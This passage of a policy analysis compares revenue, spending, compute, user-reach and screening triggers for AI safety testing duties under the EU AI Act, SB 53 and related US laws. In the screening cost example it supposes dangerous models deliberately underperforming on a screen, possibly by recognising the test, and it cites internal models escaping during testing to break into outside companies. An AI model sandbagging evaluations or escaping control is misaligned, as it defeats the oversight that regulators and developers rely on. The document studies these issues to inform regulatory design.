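A model that its developer uses only internally has no outside users, so its user reach is zero however capable it is. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Such a model can still do harm. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Counting employees as users wouldn't help much, because one engineer can run many copies of a model.

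The AI Act may still apply to these models, as Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A model usually needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and these make it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though no customer has had access to the model.

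The main objection is that, for general-purpose models, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing on the market, and a recital can't add to an article. Pistillo replies that the Act would then, oddly, cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the strongest. A company that uses its model only in California could also point to the words "in the Union".

One of the Act's research exemptions covers models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a distinction from REACH, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small, contained experiment would be exempt, but a model that helps write the company's next commercial model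 would not.

The other exemption, for testing and development before a model is in service, is harder to get around, and its limits have been disputed since the break-ins of summer 2026. MLex (2026) notes that it doesn't cover real-world testing, so the Commission could argue that the Act applies to a model that has escaped. Pistillo himself calls the status of internal models an open question. The Commission's guidelines settle only part of it, by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market.

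If Pistillo is right, the AI Act covers many internal models, but something other than reach must trigger the testing duty. For most, that would be training compute. California avoids the argument over scope by explicitly requiring large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

### Reach on the four questions

User reach becomes known later than any other quantity considered so far. Only a company with an established product can estimate it reliably before release, and internal models never have public users to count.

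Checking a user count requires the host's logs. A regulator can compare a developer's figures with those of cloud companies and app makers, but those companies also report on themselves. The Zalando ruling suggests handling gaps in the records by counting everyone the company can't rule out. This approach doesn't help with companies that never report, and a small host abroad might be hard to find.

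Few developers would game a reach trigger by turning away paying customers, but changing what gets counted is easier. A developer with 12 million users could divide them among four slightly different models with 3 million each, and stay below a trigger of 5 million without losing any users. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the users of closely related models together, which means deciding when an update creates a new model. A company just above the threshold could also dispute the counting method. The online game platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users in 2026, 1.6 million above the DSA's threshold, so a modest change in how it counts users could put it below the threshold.

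User reach is a poor measure of capability, because price and convenience also affect which model people use, and a company may give its free users a cheaper model than its paying ones. Reach is a much better guide to how many people a model's everyday errors affect. The fifteen-person virology laboratory might have 200 customers, all of them scientists, and would stay far below all of these thresholds.

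## Revenue and spending as a trigger

Most companies would need new systems to count a model's users, but they already track their revenue. California, New York and Illinois all use annual revenue to decide which developers owe the heaviest duties. Each state combines it with a training compute threshold, so the trigger depends on both the model and the company.

### The two tests in California's SB 53

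California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The policy database AGORA reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

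| Under SB 53, the developer must | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
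| Publish summaries of the assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Only large frontier developers have a testing duty, and it is indirect. Each company must describe in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This avoids the circularity because the capability thresholds apply only after compute and revenue have determined which companies are covered. But the company chooses both the thresholds and the tests, so it can meet the duty with undemanding tests if it writes an undemanding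 framework.

The revenue test can only narrow the law's coverage. The framework applies to a company's frontier models, so even the richest developer has no duty under SB 53 to assess a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. That exempts most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, according to a 4 December disclosure by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

The reasons given for the bill's revenue threshold are unrelated to which models are dangerous. The bill originally relied on compute. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that a later Assembly analysis attributes to opposition concerns.

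### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act originally used a spending test. According to JD Supra, it covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also counted some distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster explains that a 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has no rule for distilled models. New York therefore gave up a test that could cover a laboratory before it had customers, and a rule that partly addressed distillation, one of the easiest ways to stay under a compute threshold.

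Latham & Watkins calls the thresholds in the Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The law's main addition is an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that becomes large later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

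Two smaller differences affect who is covered. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. Without that exemption, a big university could meet the revenue threshold through tuition, grants and hospital income. New York and Illinois also define the "person" who develops a model to include a joint venture or a group acting in concert, whereas SB 53's list of definitions omits the word.

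### Why revenue escapes the circle

A company calculates its revenue for its investors and the tax authorities. That figure doesn't depend on how its models perform on safety tests, or on whether they are tested at all, so the company can't escape the testing duty by not finding out what its models can do.

The three laws use the previous calendar year, so by January a company knows roughly whether it will count as large for the next twelve months. If it starts a training run in March, it also knows how much compute it intends to use, so it can apply both tests before the model exists.

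SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These factors don't include how easily a developer could avoid being covered.

Revenue leaves some room for argument because SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues". Suppose a cloud company sells $700 million of access to a developer's model and passes $450 million on to the developer. The developer exceeds the threshold if it records the whole $700 million as revenue, but not if it records only its share. Accounting standards have rules for such cases, though, and an auditor can apply them without knowing anything about the model.

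A revenue threshold can also keep the number of regulated companies manageable as more models cross the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of these models will probably come from the same few rich companies, which already have staff to handle the duties.

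### What last year's revenue misses

Basing duties on the previous year's revenue delays them when a company grows quickly. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. If its sales are even through the year, it passes $500 million in early March 2027, but the full duties don't begin until 1 January 2028. Ten months is long enough to train and release another model. If a company's sales collapse, it stays in the class until the following January, then leaves even though its model is as capable as before.

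A laboratory may also have a capable model before it earns anything. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $2 billion, and it spends $800 million on computing and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells nothing and uses the model only for its own AI research. Under SB 53, this laboratory has to report serious incidents and can't punish staff who warn about serious dangers. But it could work at the frontier for years without having to assess whether the model could escape its control, because only large frontier developers have to assess internal use.

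DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, has had strong models but modest revenue. Its V3 model beat GPT-4o overall in the comparison by Hobbhahn and colleagues. In March 2025 DeepSeek published a calculation, based on one day's traffic, that it would have earned $562,027 that day, or about $205 million over a year, if it had charged the full price of its R1 model for every token. It said its actual income was much lower, partly because its app and website were free. DeepSeek's own sales were well below California's revenue threshold, though revenue from the hedge fund behind it might also count, since the two had the same founder.

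Removing the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek under the law, because in October 2025 its latest models were also below the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Yet tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

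California's legislators knew about this gap. In the opening findings of SB 53, they acknowledged that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

### Moving the revenue away from the model

A developer near the revenue threshold could try to separate the company that trains the model from the company that earns the money. The main obstacle is the affiliate rule, which adds the revenue of anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under the same control, including through intermediaries. All three states use this definition, but none defines "control" alongside it. The law firm Steptoe thinks California's affiliates could include major investors, in which case many startups with a rich backer would already count as large.

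The rule works best against a simple corporate reorganization. If a company with $5 billion in sales moves its AI training to a subsidiary with no customers, the parent's revenue still counts toward the threshold.

A spin-off is harder to catch. The company could give the laboratory's shares to its own shareholders, and if nobody then controlled both businesses, they would no longer be affiliates. The laboratory would start with no revenue of its own. But the company would lose control of what may be its most valuable asset, a large sacrifice to avoid publishing a safety framework.

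If two companies, each with $2 billion in sales, own equal shares of a laboratory as a joint venture, perhaps neither controls it. In that case, California counts only the laboratory's own revenue. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could argue that the owners and the laboratory are a group acting in concert and count all their revenue together. Neither state's law takes effect until January 2027, so no court has yet ruled on that argument.

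Licensing may be the easiest way around the rule, because a contract can move revenue to another company without giving either company control of the other. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model and licenses it to a software company, which sells $3 billion of products built on it each year and pays the laboratory $400 million. The laboratory is below the revenue threshold, while the software company is far above it but has never trained a frontier model. Neither is a large frontier developer, so nobody has to assess the model.

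The software company might lose its exemption if it fine-tuned the model. The compute count includes the original training run and any changes the developer makes to an existing model, so a regulator could argue that the software company had trained a frontier model itself. It is unclear from the definition whether a company must count compute that another company used. A legislature could close the gap more directly by counting everything that licensees earn from the model.

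New York's law helps the regulator somewhat in spotting such arrangements. A large frontier developer must file a statement naming its significant owners and renew it if it transfers ownership of a frontier model. But only large frontier developers file, so a company that has kept itself below the threshold won't have filed a statement.

Few companies currently have much reason to do this. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of a company at the threshold, and writing a framework costs much less than reorganising a business. If legislators added mandatory tests that could delay a launch, a carefully written licence would look more attractive.

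### The case for counting spending instead

A developer spends money on research and computing before it has a model to sell. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose using that spending as the trigger. A law would cover a company once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. It would then cover the laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no customers while the laboratory was still training its model.

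Much of their argument concerns weaknesses in triggers based on individual models. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The same month, OpenAI released its first o1 models, including the much smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. A trigger based on OpenAI's total spending would not have depended on the size of any one model.

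Counting a company's spending also avoids some awkward questions about which compute belongs to which model. In one of their examples, a model above the compute line discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model well below the line. Under a spending trigger, nobody has to decide whether the law should cover the second model because the first one made it possible, since the company is covered either way.

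Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider triggers that refer directly to a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive users. They raise an objection similar to the circularity problem. Much of the value of regulating frontier AI, they argue, lies in helping the government discover such properties before they are obvious, and a law can't do that if it applies only once someone has found them. They add that some risks don't belong to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a company handling its algorithmic secrets carelessly. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

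### Objections to a spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe frontier development as the work of five to ten American companies that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That is a good description of who builds the most advanced models, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a company could match today's $300 million model for about $50 million a year from now, even if computing got no cheaper. A spending trigger would probably still cover the companies at the frontier, but it would miss a company that matched last year's frontier models for less money, even if models at that level could help someone build a weapon.

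The trigger could also cover companies with no dangerous model. A carmaker might spend $600 million a year on self-driving software and never train a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal, but a law needs a way to exclude them, and the obvious way is to add a second criterion based on the company's models.

Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. A listed company usually reports its total research budget but may not separate the AI part. A developer that rents chips records the rent when it pays, while one that owns them spreads the purchase price over several years. If an investor supplies computing in exchange for shares, the two sides have to agree on a value. So developers could do the same training and report quite different costs. A statute could prescribe one method, such as valuing all computing at market rental prices,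 but the regulator would then need records of the chips as well as the accounts.

Even a perfectly accurate spending figure identifies only a company, so the law still has to specify which of its models to test and when. One solution is to give the company standing duties that cover all its work.

New York switched to revenue to bring its law closer to California's, so the switch is not evidence that a spending trigger works badly. A proposed ballot measure on file with the California Attorney General, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also uses spending. Its criteria for companies include spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development and having raised more than $1 billion for AI. It also has a "frontier capability requirement", so the circularity could return if meeting that requirement depended on test results.

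### Which companies California may cover next

California is already reconsidering its definitions. The Department of Technology collected public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power, so changing either number requires a new law.

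*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the state checks them. On that view, the main drawback of a high revenue threshold is that the state receives no risk assessments from companies below it. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring smaller developers to publish any assessments they had already done, without requiring new ones.

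In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would make revenue irrelevant to the baseline standards. Small companies would then have to pay for testing too, which is the problem that led legislators to add a revenue line.

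### Revenue and spending on the four questions

A company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts a training run, but that figure can be badly out of date by the time the model is ready. Planned spending is more useful because managers have to approve a budget before the work begins.

Revenue is probably the easiest trigger to verify. Auditors and tax authorities already check it, and a company that understates its sales to a safety regulator risks contradicting what it has told its investors. An outsider can check total spending in much the same way, but working out how much went on AI requires access to internal records.

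Hardly any developer would turn away customers to stay below a revenue line, and one that cut research to stay below a spending line would fall behind competitors. But a developer can use contracts to stay below either line. It can license its model to another company that makes the sales, or have a partner pay for the computing.

Neither figure indicates what a particular model can do. The fifteen-person virology laboratory is far below all of these thresholds. If a drug company with $40 billion in sales bought it, the laboratory would meet the revenue threshold in all three states with no change to its model. It would still have no testing duty, because its training compute is one five-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

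## Legal designs that break the circle

None of the quantities examined so far reliably identifies the virology laboratory's model. But besides choosing a quantity, a legislature decides who has to prove what, who runs the first test and who pays for it, and those decisions can break the circle even when every available measurement is rough.

The circle needs several assumptions to hold at the same time, so a law can escape it by dropping any one of them.

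| Design | The assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| A presumption the developer can rebut | The law has to know what a model can do before the duty applies |
| A cheap screen for every model | The test that triggers the duty is the same test the duty requires |
| A standing duty on the company | The duty depends on what a particular model can do |
| A test that someone else orders | The first test has to come from the developer |
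| Several triggers joined by "or" | A model can enter the class in only one way |

### A presumption the developer can rebut

A law can base the testing duty on a fact that the developer knows early. It presumes that every model with that feature needs testing unless the developer shows otherwise. The AI Act does this with training compute, so a developer whose model is above the compute threshold gains nothing by not knowing the model's capabilities.

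The fact could be about training data instead of compute. A law could presume that any model trained mainly on virology papers might help someone make a virus. It would then cover the fifteen-person laboratory from the day the laboratory chose its training data. It would also cover a model that only sorts virology papers for a library, and that model's developer would have to rebut the presumption by testing the model.

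The presumption's main cost is unnecessary tests like that one. Its weakest point is the quality of the evidence used to rebut it. Developers no longer have a reason to avoid testing, but those that want to leave the class have a reason to test badly, because a low score helps them. A developer could also submit a misleadingly low score in good faith, like GPT-4 Turbo's first result on the hacking tests. A regulator can guard against misleading scores by accepting a rebuttal only if the developer tested a version that rarely refuses, gave it good tools and let an outsider repeat the work, but these conditions make leaving the class cost nearly as much as staying in it.

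Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave only moderate support to using compute as the first filter. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the idea that compute should be used to pick out systems for further scrutiny averaged 0.68. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against it, averaging −0.17, while the others averaged 0.79. The reported private-sector averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as a dozen answers.

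### A cheap screen for every model

Under this design every developer runs a short standard test, and only models that score above a cutoff need a full evaluation. The benchmark formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues developed could serve as the screen if a law made its first step compulsory.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a broader version in another study for the Joint Research Centre. He argues that a model can lag behind the frontier in general ability and still be dangerous, so he wants two kinds of evidence to count towards the systemic-risk class. One is high general capability. The other is a demonstrated tendency to cause harm, which safety benchmarks measure by, for example, checking whether a model answers dangerous requests. He calls this a dual-trigger framework, and to limit its cost he arranges the tests in two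 tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes cheap tests of general capability, along with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated chats with users. A model that scores below a minimum and raises no red flags generally needs no further testing.
2. Models above the minimum take more demanding tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. So do models meant for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general ability.

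The rule about high-risk fields is the most likely to cover the virology laboratory's model. That model would do badly on the general tests, and the cheap tier has no biology test. But a developer knows what a model is for before training it, so the field of use can trigger a testing duty before any test has been run. Vanschoren's examples don't include virology research, so a regulator would have to add it. A developer could still try to avoid the rule by calling its product a general research assistant.

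The choice of quick tests is questionable because every model's exemption would depend partly on tests for manipulation and loss of control, which Vanschoren describes as being at an early stage. He considers cybersecurity testing quite mature, so a short hacking test might be a better candidate for the quick tier.

Many safety benchmarks are also limited as a screen because they measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that refuses all of them in the test may comply once somebody retrains it or finds a clever prompt. Developers could also train a model to refuse the exact questions in a public test. AI Luminate, a set of safety benchmarks covering 12 kinds of risk, reduces that problem by keeping some of its prompts private.

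### What a screen costs and what it misses

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 models, and 10 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows which. Screening a model costs $1,000 and a full evaluation costs $1 million. The screen catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 19 of the other 190, so 28 models need a full evaluation.

The 200 screens cost $200,000 and the 28 evaluations cost $28 million, for a total of $28.2 million. Fully evaluating all 200 models would cost $200 million. Screening therefore saves about 86% but misses one dangerous model, assuming that full evaluations are always accurate.

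About two-thirds of the total cost goes to evaluating harmless models. But the flagged group has only about two harmless models for every dangerous one, compared with 19 among all 200 models.

Suppose three of the nine dangerous models underperform on purpose. The developer may have run the test badly, or the models may have recognised it.

| | Honest results | Three models underperform |
|---|---|---|
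| Dangerous models flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless models flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Full evaluations | 28 | 25 |
| Total cost | $28.2 million | $25.2 million |
| Dangerous models among those cleared | 1 of 172 | 4 of 175 |

The screen now misses four times as many dangerous models, but the regulator sees only that the scheme costs $3 million less than expected. No one would notice a problem from the totals, because the number of flagged models could easily vary by three from year to year.

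The regulator could fully evaluate a random sample of the models that passed. Ten full evaluations would cost $10 million and have about a 21% chance of including at least one of the four dangerous models. Repeating the $1,000 screen on all 175 models would cost $175,000 and would probably expose a developer that had run it carelessly or dishonestly. Repeating the screen is much better value, but it wouldn't catch a model that also underperforms when the regulator runs the test.

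### A standing duty on the company

A law can instead identify companies, usually by their spending or revenue, and require each one to assess every model it builds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a duty like this among its principles for legislation. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. A company can schedule the start of a training run, so the duty can apply without anyone first having to ask how capable the model is.

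This works only if the law defines "frontier" by something other than capability. Anthropic (2026) did that in its June policy framework, which covers developers according to their compute, revenue and spending. The framework also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Without a compulsory screen, that change could make the trigger circular again.

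A standing duty can also supply the measurements that other rules need. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. Someone has to measure the model's capabilities to find out whether the waiting period applies, and a company that assesses every new frontier model should already have the result.

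The main drawback is paperwork for models that raise no concern. A company that trains forty small experimental models a year would have to complete forty assessments, though the law could allow a single page for most of them. The weakest point is the boundary of the list, because a company outside it has no duty to assess its models.

Proposals to strengthen California's SB 53 would add to the duties of companies the law already covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not trigger any disclosure rule under the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

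OpenAI's definition of an incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, so a model that taught an employee to make a pathogen wouldn't count. Monitoring also differs from testing, because it may reveal a dangerous ability only when the model uses it. The change would still start the duty before release, which is when the July break-in happened. Anthropic had raised other concerns when it endorsed SB 53. It said that the 10²⁶ threshold might miss some powerful models and that developers should have to give more detail about their tests.

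### A test that someone else orders

A regulator can also run or order the first test after it notices a warning sign and asks the developer for information. The AI Act's evaluation powers work roughly like this. Most developers of harmless models pay nothing, but the regulator needs scarce experts, and no test happens unless it notices a warning sign.

Much depends on how much evidence of risk a regulator needs before it can order a test. For decades, American chemicals law required so much that the EPA rarely ordered any. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require much less. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check earlier findings or follow up on a safety incident.

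However, this power would apply only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A licensed outside assessor would already be reporting on these companies at least every six months. The bill would therefore give the regulator the most freedom with the companies it knows best, while leaving obscure laboratories outside this power.

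Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee, can find warning signs sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting them and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the incident's timing supports the argument.

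Companies have started to give outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

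It is too early to tell how well this works. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. It is also expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, or about $400 million a year between them.

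Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei wants has been law in the EU since August 2025. The overlap is only partial, because Article 55 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for testing, whereas embedded evaluators would be outsiders who check how the provider tests. Both apply to the companies that everyone already watches.

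### Joining triggers with "or" and with "and"

A law can use several triggers at once. If it joins them with "or", the duty applies when any one of them is met. If it joins them with "and", the duty applies only when all of them are met.

Suppose the regulator in the earlier example adds a compute threshold to its screen, and three dangerous models still underperform on the screen. The compute threshold flags 30 of the 200 models, six of which are dangerous. Eight models exceed both the compute threshold and the screen's cutoff, and four of those are dangerous.

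| Trigger | Full evaluations | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| Compute alone | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Screen **or** compute | 47 | 8 | 2 |
| Screen **and** compute | 8 | 4 | 6 |

At $1 million each, the evaluations cost $47 million if either trigger is enough ("or") and $8 million if both are required ("and"). The "or" rule misses half as many dangerous models as either trigger alone, because the compute trigger catches two of those the screen misses. The "and" rule spares nearly all the harmless models but misses most of the dangerous ones.

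Joining the thresholds with "or" also makes evasion harder. A developer has to stay below every threshold to avoid the testing duty, so distilling a model to save compute doesn't help if the model then does well on the screening test. If the thresholds are joined with "and", the developer only has to stay below whichever one is easiest.

Recent American proposals tend to join their conditions with "and". The FRONTIER Act's main duties would apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, *and* has had more than $50 million in revenue, *and* has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales and no rich parent company would never meet all three conditions. Anthropic proposes a threshold of more than 10²⁵ FLOP *and* either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue *or* more than $1 billion a year in AI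 research spending. That would cover the same laboratory once it spent enough. Neither proposal would cover the virology laboratory.

Another problem with the FRONTIER Act is that the official in charge could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these make dangerous models possible with less compute. Two years could also pass between reviews. Experts in the Oxford survey agreed strongly (1.47) that thresholds should be future-proof, which in the survey meant updating them often.

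Vanschoren recommends a dual trigger that classifies models on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, which could mean that a model must meet both criteria or just one. He adds safety benchmarks to find dangerous models that general tests miss, and they can do that only if meeting either criterion is enough.

Participants in the survey agreed that there should be several thresholds with different roles and metrics (1.13), and they leaned against a single compute threshold (−0.53). In a public consultation alongside the survey, 26 of the 45 participants said that other thresholds should complement compute, and only 3 thought compute was enough.

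### The burden, and who should carry it

One objection to all of these designs is that they make developers pay for tests before anyone knows which risks are real. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he once shared this view because he thought early legislation in 2023 and 2024 could easily have created pointless requirements while missing the most serious risks. He now considers the risks clear enough to justify mandatory testing.

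Someone who disagrees with him could still accept a screen, because its burden is so uneven. In the example with honest results, the developers of 172 models pay $1,000 each and have no further duties. A screen may also be easier to pass into law, because many developers already run short benchmarks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills in the United States had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This is evidence about what legislators will accept, not about which tests are worth their cost.

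Small developers have a stronger complaint. The virology laboratory can afford $1,000, but a false alarm would cost it $1 million, more than three times what it spent on training the model. Exempting small companies would spare them this cost but leave their dangerous models untested. It would be better for the government to pay for the full evaluation when a small developer's model fails the screen. If 8 of the 28 flagged models came from small developers, this would cost $8 million. Vanschoren also suggests shared testing infrastructure, which would lower the bill. Even with a subsidy, the laboratory would still lose several weeks.

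### Who can be trusted with the test

Most of these designs can leave the developer to measure its own model, and the experts surveyed were wary of that. Of all the statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42).

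Participants were less hostile to companies checking whether their own systems had crossed a threshold. They rated such checks 0.79 on average, close to the 0.89 for checks by state bodies but below the 1.28 for checks by accredited third parties. They also preferred checks before deployment (1.46) to checks during training (0.83). They answered in the autumn of 2024, almost two years before models broke into outside companies during testing, and might rank the two stages differently now.

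The usual remedy for distrust of self-assessment is an outside evaluator, but proposals differ on what the evaluator would do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants qualified third parties to carry out the mandatory tests. Under the framework Anthropic published with the essay, developers test their own models, while an independent evaluator examines the models and publishes a review of the developer's risk report. An evaluator who starts from the developer's report may be slower to notice a half-hearted test than one who runs the test.

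A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". The company suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so whether it meets the condition on other business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

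Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would choose their own assessors, but only from organisations with a government licence. An assessor could lose its licence if it approved a model whose safeguards proved inadequate. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they faced.

These schemes also depend on institutions that barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised an OpenAI proposal for explaining how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an outside assessor would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first assessor with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation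 qualified.
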